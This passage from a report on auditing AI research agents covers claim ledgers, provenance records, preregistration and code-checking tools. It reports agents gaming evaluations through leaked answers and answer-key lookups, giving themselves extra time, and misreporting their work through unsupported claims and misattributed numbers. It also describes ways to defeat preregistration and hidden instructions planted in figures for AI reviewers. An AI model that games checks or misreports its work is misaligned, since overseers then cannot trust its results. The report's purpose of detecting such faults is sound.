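| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

From the paper alone, the auditor was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance, with an F1 of 0.48. It was more likely to suspect leakage in a sound project than in a faulty one. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, with an F1 of 0.75, but it still flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten had a fault, about 22% of its flags would be correct with the logs and code and 11% with the paper alone, barely better than choosing projects at random.

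The 51% partly reflects the study's design. Leakage and misused metrics were rare or absent in the real projects, so Luo and colleagues planted them. They planted leakage by changing the code and the logs, but they do not mention changing the papers. If the papers stayed the same, no reader could have beaten chance on those projects. But a real team can also write the same paper after a sound run and after a faulty one, and even a better reader could not tell from the paper which run it came from.

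Both the systems and the auditor are now old, and newer models are probably better at reading papers. In a November 2026 benchmark that Torres summarizes, researchers planted 357 errors in real astrophysics and machine-learning papers and found gaps of about 50 percentage points between frontier models' detection rates. The choice of model therefore matters to an overseer who relies on text-only review. A good enough reader could find the planted errors in the text, but newer research agents still make errors that don't appear there, such as the mismatches between paper and code that were the most common fault in *Into the Unknown*. *DiscoveryAgent* also compares its auditors with a control that sees only the report.

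### The agents' journal

The agent-run journal mentioned earlier was part of *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 study by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues. According to Maier, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace for twelve weeks and wrote 936 studies. The humans provided hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from.

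In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. Its text-only referees objected to the corrected drafts almost as often as to the broken ones (10 of 16 against 11 of 16). The agent that edited the journal concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

A guest editor then tested 276 of the criticisms by turning them into scripts and running them on the deposited data. Of the 156 criticisms rated major, 77 overturned the paper's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 rated minor. Major criticisms were therefore about two and a half times as likely to overturn the conclusion. But an editor who rejected papers on every major criticism would have been acting, about half the time, on an objection that left the conclusion intact. Ignoring the minor criticisms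 would have meant missing 24 that overturned it. A referee's criticism is best treated as a suggestion for a test to run.

Reading the code worked much better. When the referees stopped during an outage, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious fault in each. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant.

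All 21 configurations of text-only AI judges that the researchers tried also failed a sanity check involving papers with their words scrambled. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, mentions a separate experiment in which one change to the instructions raised an AI reviewer's acceptance rate more than fourfold on the same papers. Torres also points to cases in which authors hid instructions to AI reviewers inside published figures.

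Some faults were visible in the text, without the logs. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. This is a mistake because a study can be too small to detect a real effect. A reviewer can also see what type of contribution a paper makes. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning (teaching a model new things without erasing the old) with 166 conference papers by humans. They found that 90% of the human papers and 20% of the agents' studies introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon.

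The study's best-known finding, that the agents produced more rigorous research than humans, calls for more caution. The finding, reported in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026), comes from a comparison with 202 human preprints, in which the agents' papers scored about two points higher out of ten for rigor and for matching their claims to the evidence. The raters were two Gemini models that read only the text, so they could assess whether a paper described careful work but could not check whether the agents had done it. The advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured replication process. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

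### How disclosure can count against a paper

Two papers might rest on the same experiment, in which some of the test questions had leaked into the training data. One discloses the leak and weakens its claim to match, while the other gives no sign of it. A referee who sees only the text can object to the leak only in the first paper, so the honest paper gets the worse review and the one that omits the leak passes.

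The objection to the first paper may be valid, since a leak is still a weakness after the authors admit it. But a referee would be wrong to give it the same weight as before the correction, when the claim was stronger and readers did not know about the leak. A referee needs the code or the logs to know what the authors could have hidden, and so to give them credit for disclosing it.

This is a bigger problem when a team revises its paper until the review score is high enough, as ScientistTwo and ARIS do. The easiest way to remove an objection may be to delete the sentence that prompted it. An overseer who has several drafts can look for limitations that appear in an early draft but not in the last. If the paper reports no new experiment that would explain the removal, the overseer should ask for one.

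### Comparison with human peer review

If reviewing only the text is too weak a check on agents' research, it was never a very strong check on human research either. Journals have nearly always judged human research mainly from the text, and human referees miss the same kinds of faults. Torres cites a World Bank audit that found substantive coding errors in 26 of 110 published articles in economics and political science. The biomedical papers with invented references were also published.

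But human science does not depend on referees alone, since colleagues evidently see a lot that referees don't. Crone and Green recount the case of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who invented data for 55 of his own publications and for ten of his students' doctoral theses. Stapel always collected the data himself and gave it to his collaborators, which put them in much the same position as an overseer who receives only the output. Journals published the papers, which looked almost too perfect. He was exposed after three young researchers noticed oddities in his data sets, such as large numbers of duplicated rows. Across 21 surveys, about 15% of scientists said they had seen a colleague commit misconduct, while 2% admitted to it themselves.

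In a multi-agent research team, each agent's colleagues are other agents, often running on the same model. Whatever they notice stays in messages that the overseer doesn't have. No agent risks its career by staying silent or stands to gain by reporting a fault to an outsider.

Published numbers alone have sometimes started an investigation of a human researcher. Uri Simonsohn, a behavioral scientist, became suspicious of Lawrence Sanna's results because the effects were so strong and some of the standard deviations so small. But evidence from a paper's text is slow to have consequences. Nick Brown and James Heathers, who devised GRIM, wrote a 50-page report on ten studies by the French psychologist Nicolas Guéguen. His university called for two retractions, but four years after the report only one had taken place.

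Agents can also produce work faster than people can review it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) ran agents on problems in optimization theory and physical science. Within weeks, the agents had produced so many notes, drafts and proofs that the two researchers estimated a full review would take them months. An overseer of agents also can't assume, as referees of human work usually can, that someone spent months on the paper and understands it well enough to answer questions.

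When investigators asked Dirk Smeesters, another psychologist whose results had looked suspicious, for his data, he said he had lost it when a home computer failed. A team of AI agents, by contrast, works on computers that can log every step, so its operators have little excuse for not having a record. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code with every paper that an AI system produces.

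## Which records to require before the work begins

The overseer should settle the list of required records before the team starts. Luo and colleagues recommend asking for the logs and code with every paper, but that works only if the team has kept them, and most of the papers in *Into the Unknown* lacked adequate records. If the overseer asks for a plan late, an agent that has seen the results can write a plausible one in seconds, and it is hard to tell from one written beforehand.

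| Record | What it should contain | What the overseer can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The question, the required tests, and what counts as success or failure | Whether the team answered the question it received |
| Time-stamped analysis plan | The planned runs, measures and comparisons, and the rule for judging them | Whether the team chose its analysis before seeing the results |
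| Run logs | Every run, including crashed and abandoned ones, with settings, seed and outputs | How many attempts lie behind a reported score |
| Evaluator output | Scores and review verdicts, stored where the agents cannot edit them | Whether a score or an approval is genuine |
| Versioned code and data | The exact version behind each result | Whether the described method is the one that ran |
| Claim ledger | Each claim in the paper, with the file that supports it | Where each number came from |

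### The specification

Agents on long runs lose track of their instructions, so a specification has to exist outside their conversation. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, describe a run of The AI Scientist that was supposed to reduce the computation needed to train a model without losing accuracy. Accuracy rose, but so did the amount of computation, and the run's paper still presented the result as a gain in efficiency. In another run, the plan called for several settings of a validation procedure. Later code changes left only one, but the write-up described them all.

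*ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) describes a system that keeps the research question, and the result that would refute the hypothesis, in a file that the agents are not allowed to change. Each job has a contract that names the question the job serves, the files the agent may touch, the artifacts it must produce and the claims it must not make. A line in the contract requiring the reported score to come from the configuration that the team releases would have helped the invented team with 12 configurations.

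### Preregistration, and how to defeat it

Human researchers in several fields preregister their studies by publishing their predictions and planned experiments before they begin. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, this lets reviewers tell a prediction from a "postdiction", a hypothesis formed or improved after seeing the data. Researchers generally recommend preregistration, although it can add stress and make projects longer. AI conferences and journals did not require it when that paper appeared.

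Agents need this discipline more than people do because extra attempts take them so little effort. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that, in studies that use agents as participants, trying another combination of prompt, model and settings takes almost no effort, so effort no longer limits the search as it once did. If none of the invented team's 12 configurations has any real effect, and each gets an independent test with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one looks significant is 46%.

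A team can get around preregistration by running its experiments before it files a plan. For example, it could try 12 configurations, see that the seventh did best, file a plan to test only that one, and run it again. The time stamp would prove that the plan came before the registered run, but it could not rule out an earlier, unregistered run.

To close this gap, the overseer has to control something the team needs. The overseer could hold back the final test data until the team submits its plan, or provide the computers and log every job on them. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a neater solution for studies that use a language model in the analysis. The researchers fix their procedure and a list of eligible future models, then run the final analysis on the first of those models to come out, so nobody can have tried that model beforehand.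 The protection is partial. Four of the six models released after the paper's own preregistration had at least one configuration that would have allowed p-hacking (searching for an analysis that gives the desired result), though a team would have had to pick that configuration in advance.

Someone also has to compare the plan with the paper. Fujimura had the research agents commit their plans before the experiments, and the reviewer checked the order. In one run, the agent wrote a rule for when an effect would count, then ignored it in the abstract of its draft. In another, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. The reviewer caught both. Fujimura also departed from the study's own preregistration and counted a pilot run that the plan had excluded, a change made after three of the later results were known. Fujimura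 disclosed this, so readers can allow for it.

### Logs and verdicts that the agents cannot rewrite

The log has to include failed runs, because a log of only successful runs does little to expose an agent that repeats a run until the score is good. It also has to be complete enough to reconstruct each run. Ding and colleagues require the seed and a record of the prompts, tool calls, model and outputs, and they don't accept a screenshot or a selected transcript as a substitute. In ResearchLoop, agents may add evidence files but may not rewrite or delete them, and a failed run or missing file becomes a "blocker" that carries over into the next version of the project. When Xia and Wang used the system to manage their own paper, they had recorded 14 blockers after three versions.

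The agents should not be the only ones keeping the log, even if nobody suspects them of cheating. In three of Fujimura's runs, the software condensed the agent's conversation to save space. The agent then treated an old message as new, although it had replied to it before, and gave itself as much as 260 extra seconds. Fujimura took all the times from the management agent's records instead. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that the agent under control often records its own approvals, so something other than that agent should record those too.

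Digitally signing a record makes later tampering detectable. *Assay* (2026), a system for AI-assisted software development, signs every line of its ledger with a secret key. In a supervised setup, the program that carries out the agent's tool calls holds the key, and the agent never sees it. To correct a claim, the system adds a new entry that refers to the old one. The signature doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was added.

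For code and data, the usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the hash. If each run's log includes the hashes of its code and data, the overseer can later confirm that the released files are the ones the run used.

### A ledger entry

A claim ledger lists the paper's claims and links each one to its evidence. The entry below, for the invented example, mostly follows Xia and Wang's format, but the row on what would refute the claim comes from *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), which proposes replacing papers with packages of files that agents can read.

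| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | C12: "The released program scores 87.3%." |
| Type | Numerical |
| Subject | Configuration 4 |
| Evidence | results/config_07.json, field "accuracy" |
| Value in that file | 87.3% |
| Refuted if | The result file for configuration 4 has a different value |
| Checked by | A script outside the team |
| Status | Contradicted: the file belongs to configuration 7, and configuration 4 scored 85.0% |

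The "subject" row matters most here. DREAMS, a simulation system described in the University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness*, makes its agents give a source for every value that a human has marked as sensitive. It then checks that the source exists and contains the same value. These checks catch invented sources, but the 87.3% would pass them because configuration 7's file exists and contains that number. Finding the error requires comparing what the claim is about with what the file is about.

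Requiring evidence before a claim can enter the paper seems to change what agents write. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none of those claims held up. Its claims matched its results only when the system made it pass verification checks. Xia and Wang tested ResearchLoop on 16 software-research tasks, running each three times. The share of unsupported claims was 8.4 percentage points lower than with an ordinary prompt, a 63% reduction, though the difference across tasks was not statistically significant (p = .081). The script that graded the reports checked whether each claim could be traced to evidence, but not whether the evidence was good, which takes judgment.

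AI can supply some of that judgment, but it also raises false alarms. In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, Chen, Yu and Wang (2026) gave an agent 2,335 claims, each with a packet of evidence. The agent sent back 1,270 of the 1,435 claims whose evidence was contradictory, mixed or missing, but also 295 of the 900 that were properly supported.

### Provenance records: the W3C PROV model

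A longer trail of files and processing steps lies behind the ledger. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a common format for such trails. Its three basic parts are entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a dataset, a chart or one version of a document. An activity is a process or event that uses existing entities or generates new ones. An agent is a person, organization or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity.

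Gil and Miles (2013), in *PROV Model Primer*, explain the model with a blogger, Betty, who suspects a mistake in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She can trace it backwards:

1. The chart is an entity, and a drawing activity generated it.
2. The drawing activity used another entity, a set of figures grouped by region.
3. An earlier activity generated those figures from a government dataset and a list of regions.
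4. One agent, Derek, was associated with both activities, and he acted on behalf of a company, Chart Generators Inc.

Betty now knows which files to compare and whom to ask. PROV can also record when each step happened and whether the agent followed a plan. PROV treats a revised document as a new entity, so the old version keeps its own history.

In the invented example, the same method leads from the paper to the analyst's table, and from the table to all 12 result files, but it doesn't show which of those files the sentence about 87.3% depends on. Rasheed and colleagues criticize PROV for this, saying that it records how a system produced its output but doesn't clearly link a claim to the evidence for it.

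### Making claims part of the record

The software that companies use to monitor AI agents has a similar limitation. It records calls to models and tools, which may run to thousands of entries, and the false sentence is somewhere inside one of them. In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose instead recording every draft, table, result file, plan and claim under a permanent identifier. The log would show which operation made each item and from what inputs, who or what evaluated it, and which candidates the team discarded. It would also include human interventions, such as an order to change the plan.

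A claim in this scheme carries an "evidence binding", which records the file, the exact field and the value that a person or program read from it. In one example, a draft reports 87.4 where the metrics file has 84.7. A program extracts the claim from the draft and binds it to the file, and a checker records the failure, both numbers and the checker's version. A reviewer can then retrieve and read only the claims in the final draft that failed their checks. The call logs remain available for debugging, and the whole record can be exported to PROV, with items as entities and operations as activities.

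This is still a proposal. Yin and colleagues suggest testing it by giving reviewers agent-written papers with and without such records and timing how long they take to find unsupported claims. They also leave open how finely to divide the work, since not every scratch file needs an identifier.

### XCIENTIST

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, built a research system called XCIENTIST around links of this kind and measured the result. Its evidence graph is a database drawn from nearly 50,000 computer science papers. The graph stores methods, their limitations, the baselines and datasets used to test them, and the passages that report these details. XCIENTIST consults the graph when proposing an idea and again when deciding how to test it.

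Each stage of the experiments has a validation contract that lists the inputs, the operations the working agent may carry out, the files it must deliver and the checks those files must pass. A separate validator inspects the files, and a written progress summary is never enough to complete a stage. The plan must also include a test for each component of the proposed method, with only that component switched off, so a method with five components needs five tests.

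Wang and colleagues define claim drift as an unresolved mismatch between a claim the system has accepted and the sources, code or experiments behind it. In one project, XCIENTIST's plan was to add corrections to an existing traffic-forecasting model, but the first version replaced the model altogether. Crediting that version's score to the planned corrections would have been claim drift, but openly revising both the plan and the claims would not.

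Their audit covered three projects and three kinds of link: from sources to idea, from idea to code, and from experiments to conclusion. For each of the nine combinations, they calculated the share of claims that had a confirmed mismatch or that the auditor could not verify. XCIENTIST's rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%. Three other systems' rates ranged from 10% to 100%, and each system had a higher rate than XCIENTIST in all nine combinations.

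A claim that needs more than one kind of link appears more than once in the pooled counts, so these figures are not error rates.

| System | Links checked | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Mismatches found later among the unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) | 1 of 26 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) | 8 of 56 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) | 10 of 65 |
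| AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) | 16 of 51 |

About 93% of the gap between XCIENTIST and the other three combined comes from unverifiable links. EvoScientist did about as well as XCIENTIST on confirmed mismatches alone. XCIENTIST's main advantage was that auditors could find its evidence.

The last column comes from a second, wider search by GPT-6-Astra with web access. For the three other systems, it found support for 113 of the 172 unverifiable links, found mismatches in 34 and left 25 unresolved. A claim without records is therefore more likely to be sound than not, but an overseer who accepts every such claim will accept many false ones.

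The comparison has weaknesses. XCIENTIST's developers ran the audit, each system made different claims, and the other systems may have fared worse because their records were fitted to a format that was not their own. Human reviewers checked 20 of the verdicts and changed six, five of them because they found records that the automated audit had missed. The study also cannot separate the effect of the evidence graph from that of the contracts.

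### What public systems release

Before requiring these records, an overseer should find out whether the system can produce them. Ding and colleagues classified systems on seven dimensions: which research stages they automate, how autonomous they are, how their developers evaluate them, which artifacts are public, where humans step in, how they check that an idea is new, and whether they disclose how they selected their results.

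| Disclosed or released | Systems, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| At least one point where a human steps in | 21 |
| Code | 20 |
| Prompts | 17 |
| How the reported results were selected | 16 |
| Seeds or execution traces | 9 |
| A method for checking novelty | 9 |

The counts for released artifacts are the most reliable. A second person relabeled ten of the systems from their abstracts and agreed with the first person on 90% of the artifact labels, but on only 60% of the selection and novelty labels. Ding and colleagues also recommend time-stamped preregistration but did not count how many systems use it.

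### What the agents' written reasoning is worth

Even a full log of actions doesn't show why an agent chose one baseline over another. Rerunning the work may not reveal the reason, because the model can choose differently the second time. Many agents write out their reasoning as they go, but that text may not accurately explain their choices.

An agent's recorded reasoning is most useful for finding where it made a decision. If an experiment in the plan never ran, a search of the reasoning may show when the agent dropped it, and the overseer can then examine the commands and files from that point. Sometimes the text amounts to a confession, like Claude Fable 5's remark about fishing for better checkpoints.

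But the text might not describe what produced the decision. Studies have found that reasoning models can leave out things that changed their answers, and that newer models solve increasingly hard problems without writing down the steps. Models can also adjust what they write when they have a reason to. So an admission of wrongdoing deserves more weight than an innocent explanation. In the invented example, the overseer would have good reason to suspect deliberate selection if the analyst had written "use the best score in the table", but could not conclude that the mix-up was an accident just because the analyst had written nothing of the kind.

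### What the records cost

Writing the records need not take long. Xia and Wang report that a task contract took them less than five minutes, and software did the file checks. Storage is a bigger burden, because saved models and raw data take up far more room than text. Yin and colleagues suggest keeping identifiers and hashes for most files and full evidence bindings only for selected claims. But the team cannot recover a deleted file from its hash, so it must keep anything the overseer may want to rerun.

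Traces can contain confidential material, such as patient data, trade secrets or unpublished ideas, and a team may have good reasons to withhold them. Yin and colleagues allow redaction to hide an entry's contents but never its existence. Otherwise a reviewer cannot tell private evidence from missing evidence. If a headline claim depends on a hidden file, the overseer can ask for someone both sides trust to inspect it.

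A complete trace of a week's work by ten agents is too long for anyone to read, and a team could hide an inconvenient run in it. So the overseer should agree in advance on a few questions that a program can answer from the records: how many runs the team made, which planned runs are missing, which claims have no evidence, and which files changed after the final evaluation. A short trial before the real work will show whether the system can answer them.

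## Tracing each claim to its evidence

To trace a claim, the overseer follows it from the sentence in the paper to the publication, result file or code behind it, then judges whether that evidence supports the sentence. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) calls these two requirements completeness and correctness. The 87.3% in the invented example meets only the first, because it can be traced to a file but that file belongs to another configuration.

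### Citation claims: read what the cited work says

After confirming that a cited work exists, the overseer has to get the full text, find the passage that bears on the claim and compare it with the claim. The comparison should cover strength and scope as well as topic. For example, a study that found a possible link in mice does not support a sentence about what a drug does in people.

Human authors often cite sources that do not properly support their claims. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of references in medical papers did not properly support the text, with major errors in 11.9%. A few bad citations are therefore weak evidence that an agent's paper is unusual, though each one still leaves a claim without support.

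Software can do much of this tracing. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that extracts every sentence with a citation, downloads the cited papers, and has a language model pick out the relevant passages and give a verdict. Its main weakness is access to the papers. It obtained the full text of 571 of 992 references (57.6%), with rates of 86% in computer science and 35% in biomedicine. Finding the right passage is also hard, especially in whole papers, where it was among the tool's top three results for 68% of claims, compared with 98% in abstracts.

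On eight manuscripts, the tool's verdict matched a person's 71% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the tool gave the more cautious verdict, "partially supported", where the person chose "supported". The tool took 11 minutes on a typical manuscript, so an overseer could run it on every manuscript and read only the passages behind the doubtful verdicts.

Two other tools save effort. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) starts with the abstract and uses a passage from the paper only when necessary. The citation checker in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) picks at most ten important statements per paper. Its model is also instructed to use only the attached publication, which limits the influence of any prior information the model has about the work.

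An overseer who has the trace can also see which cited papers the agents never opened, and check those first. DeepScientist, one of the research systems that Meng and colleagues audited, was instructed to use its search tools for citations. It never used them while writing its 15 papers, and 42 of its 201 references did not exist.

### Numerical claims: find the run that produced the number

The obvious way to check the 87.3% is to search the team's files for it. The search finds the number in the analyst's summary table and again in a result file, so the claim looks well supported. It is safer to start from what the sentence describes:

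1. The sentence says that the released program scores 87.3%, and the released code is configuration 4.
2. The result file for configuration 4 contains 85.0%.
3. The file that contains 87.3% belongs to configuration 7, which has different settings.
4. The analyst's table mixes results from different configurations, and the writer took the number from there.
5. A rerun of the released code gives 85.0%.

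Releasing configuration 7 instead would make the sentence true, but it would raise the question of whether the team picked that configuration because it did best of the 12.

To measure how common this kind of error is, Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 256 numbers from 18 of the papers that agents wrote for *Into the Unknown*. They set aside 45 that were extraction errors or settings. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 were misattributed, meaning they existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 did not appear in any usable record. The sample deliberately overrepresented numbers that an automatic checker had approved. After correcting for this, they estimate that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed.

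| What the paper reported | What the number was |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The result of the baseline method |
| An average over three seeds | The result for one seed |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A running time of 1.57 seconds |
| A result of 0.1000 | A configuration setting |

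Some of the six missing numbers seem to have come from earlier publications, and others from calculations that the agent made while writing and never saved, so even these numbers were not necessarily invented. The labels look fairly reliable. Two annotators separately labeled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 94% of them, although both belonged to the research team.

A search for the value alone accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one of the study's two samples and 95% in the other, because agents leave so many numbers in their files that almost any value turns up somewhere. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly changed the reported numbers to make sure they were wrong, 88% still matched an entry.

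### A checker that reads the context

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also compares the words around the two numbers. For a number in a sentence, it takes the words nearby. For a number in a table, it takes the row label, the column header and the caption. For an entry in a result file, it takes the entry's label and the file's name and location. The score for each possible match is

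shared words ÷ √(words in the claim × different words in the two together)

One paper reported that a "half-chain entropy" rose to 0.8749. The best match was an entry of 0.87487 labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38, above the program's minimum of 0.12. The result of 0.1000 in the table above matched 24 entries, but the best of them, the configuration setting, scored 0.11, below the minimum.

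A high score can still be a coincidence, so the program repeats the search with up to ten decoys. These are false values made by moving the reported number up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in its last decimal place. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies the reported number only if it scores higher than every decoy, because otherwise the context does not distinguish it from a false value.

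The two tests catch different errors. Among the labeled numbers, the context score raised the traceable share of accepted numbers from 77% to 92%, and adding the decoys did not raise it further. But the decoys cut acceptance of deliberately false values from 18.9% to 1.3%, which would matter if an agent had invented its results.

Either test could miss the 87.3%. Suppose the claim's words are "released", "program" and "accuracy", and the entry's are "results", "config" and "accuracy". They share one of five distinct words, so the score is 1 ÷ √(3 × 5), or 0.26. Unless another configuration scored one of the decoy values, the program would accept the error. The sentence doesn't mention configuration 4, so someone has to supply that fact before comparing words can help.

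### "Not verified" does not mean "false"

Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, 78 (92%) were traceable. But it certified only 23% of the numbers in papers that were not used to develop it, after correcting for how the sample was chosen. Across both samples, the annotators could trace 80 of the 126 numbers that the checker did not certify. It often missed traceable numbers because the sentence contained several numbers, or because a log line or a vaguely labeled entry looked like a better match.

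An overseer who rejected every uncertified number would therefore be wrong more often than right, as would one who rejected every unverifiable link in the XCIENTIST audit. A failed check can mean that the claim is wrong, that the records are poor or that the checker is weak, and the overseer has to find out which.

The result is still useful for deciding what to read. In the labeled samples, 37% of the uncertified numbers were unsupported, compared with 8% of the certified ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the claims and the checker's three best matches for each. The model accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Among the numbers not used to tune any method, both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. An overseer short of time could accept the numbers that pass both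 tests and read the others.

Much of this work would be unnecessary if the writer inserted values directly from labeled result files instead of retyping them. The invented team's writer might still have inserted the value from the wrong file, but there would have been a record of which file it was.

### Methodological claims: compare the paper with the code

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, distinguish three ways in which a paper and its code can disagree:

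- The code does something different from the description, such as normalizing the data by another formula.
- The paper describes a step that the code does not contain.
- The code contains an important step that the paper does not mention.

The overseer therefore has to compare the paper and the code in both directions. For each step the paper describes, the overseer finds the code that carries it out and confirms that the program used that code in the reported run. The overseer also lists the steps in the code that affect the result and looks for each one in the paper.

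Baumgärtner and Gurevych don't count every difference between a paper and its code. They leave out routine programming details and any default setting that differs from the paper if the user can change it to match. To check an actual result, though, the overseer needs the settings that the team used, which may be in a configuration file or the command that started the run. In *Into the Unknown*, one paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten seeds where the agent had run nine, although both programs may have been able to do what the papers described.

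Language models do part of this comparison well. Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models papers and code with 92 known discrepancies, most of which people had found while trying to reproduce the work. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of them. The discrepancies they flagged were usually real, but they missed so many that a report of no discrepancies was weak evidence that the paper and code matched. They had particular trouble when the paper left out a step, which leaves no sentence to compare with the code. Newer models may find more.

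A paper can report a score close to what its code produces and still misdescribe its method. In one paper that Meng and colleagues audited, the reported score was within 3% of the code's result. The paper described a system called STAR, with a compact encoding for detecting conflicts, a quick estimate of costs and a special placement of certain transactions, but the code included none of these features.

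### Reading the repository and running it

*ReAgent* is a system that checks both the code and the results. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, describe how it works:

1. It turns each claim into a "claim contract", which lists the method, dataset, settings and metric involved, the reported result, and where the claim appears in the paper.
2. It reads the instructions, configuration files and launch scripts in the repository (the folder of released code), and then the code relevant to the claims.
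3. It links each claim to the code that should support it, notes any mismatch, and specifies a test for each claim that needs one.
4. A review agent plans the tests and a second agent runs them. The second agent may repair a broken file path, but it may not change the method.
5. The system labels each result as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced, and attaches the evidence.

Shen and colleagues tested it on the output of AutoSOTA, an automated research system that had released 188 repositories. They set aside 92 as impossible to verify, 79 of them because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. Of the other 96, 28 had at least one mismatch between the claims and the code. The most common mismatches were methods that differed substantially from their descriptions (10 repositories) and leaked test data or answers (7).

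Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and with an adapted version of Luo and colleagues' auditor that only reads code. All three used GPT-5.4. The counts in this table were calculated from the rates Shen and colleagues report.

| Auditor | Repositories flagged for a mismatch | Real mismatches found, out of 28 | Correct on whether the results reproduced | Correct on both questions |
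|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Luo auditor | 94 of 96 | 28 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Codex | 66 of 96 | 19 | 79% | 35% |
| ReAgent | 39 of 96 | 23 | 91% | 71% |

ReAgent was much better than the other two, but 16 of its 39 warnings were false alarms. It correctly judged whether there was a mismatch in 78% of the repositories. An auditor that never reported a mismatch would have been right in 71%, but it would have caught none of the mismatches.

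The strongest argument for using both methods is that eight of the 33 repositories that reproduced their reported numbers had code that did not match the claims. In one, the report credited an improvement to one technique while the program used another. All eight would have passed a rerun, but ReAgent caught seven by reading the code.

The "blocked" label prevents the opposite mistake, treating an untested claim as refuted. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent got 30.66. The file that should have held a trained model was a web page, so the main part of the program could not run and ReAgent had not tested the claim.

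### Conclusion claims: test the step as well as the numbers

Suppose the invented paper concludes that the released program, at 87.3%, beats the best earlier one, at 86.0%, by 1.3 points. The conclusion depends on the two scores, the subtraction, and the assumption that both programs were scored on the same test. The subtraction is correct, but once the overseer replaces 87.3% with 85.0%, the released program is one point below the earlier one. Writing out what a conclusion depends on makes such failures easy to find.

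Splitting the conclusion into parts also helps. *SciLens* (2026), a tool that checks claims against tables and figures, counts a claim as supported only if every central part follows from the evidence. "Faster and more accurate on every dataset" needs a speed comparison and an accuracy comparison for each dataset. But SciLens also labels a claim "refuted" when the evidence for one part is missing or unclear, and an overseer should separate those cases from ones where the evidence contradicts the claim.

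Explanations are harder to check than comparisons. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked coding agents to find a way to distinguish muons from electrons in a simulated detector, where they could use the arrival times of the light each particle produced. In 7 of 28 runs, the agent reported a result that held under the conditions it had tested, but defended it with a general explanation that its own data contradicted. For example, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash argued that light from electrons should always arrive more spread out in time than light from muons, but its results showed the reverse when the detector was 20 or 25 meters away.

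Eulig proposes a four-step check:

1. Find the paper's explanation of why the result holds.
2. Turn it into a prediction about a condition that the team did not use to support the explanation, including which of two quantities should be larger.
3. Look for that condition in the existing data, or run the experiment once more under it.
4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the claim before anyone relies on it.

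This check exposed four of the seven false explanations using data already in the agents' results. Exposing the other three required recalculating a measurement that Eulig already knew to be sound, which is seldom possible in new research. Eulig designed both checks after identifying the seven cases, so catching all seven does not show how often the checks would catch false explanations in other work. Passing a check is also weaker evidence than failing one, because a wrong explanation can make a correct prediction.

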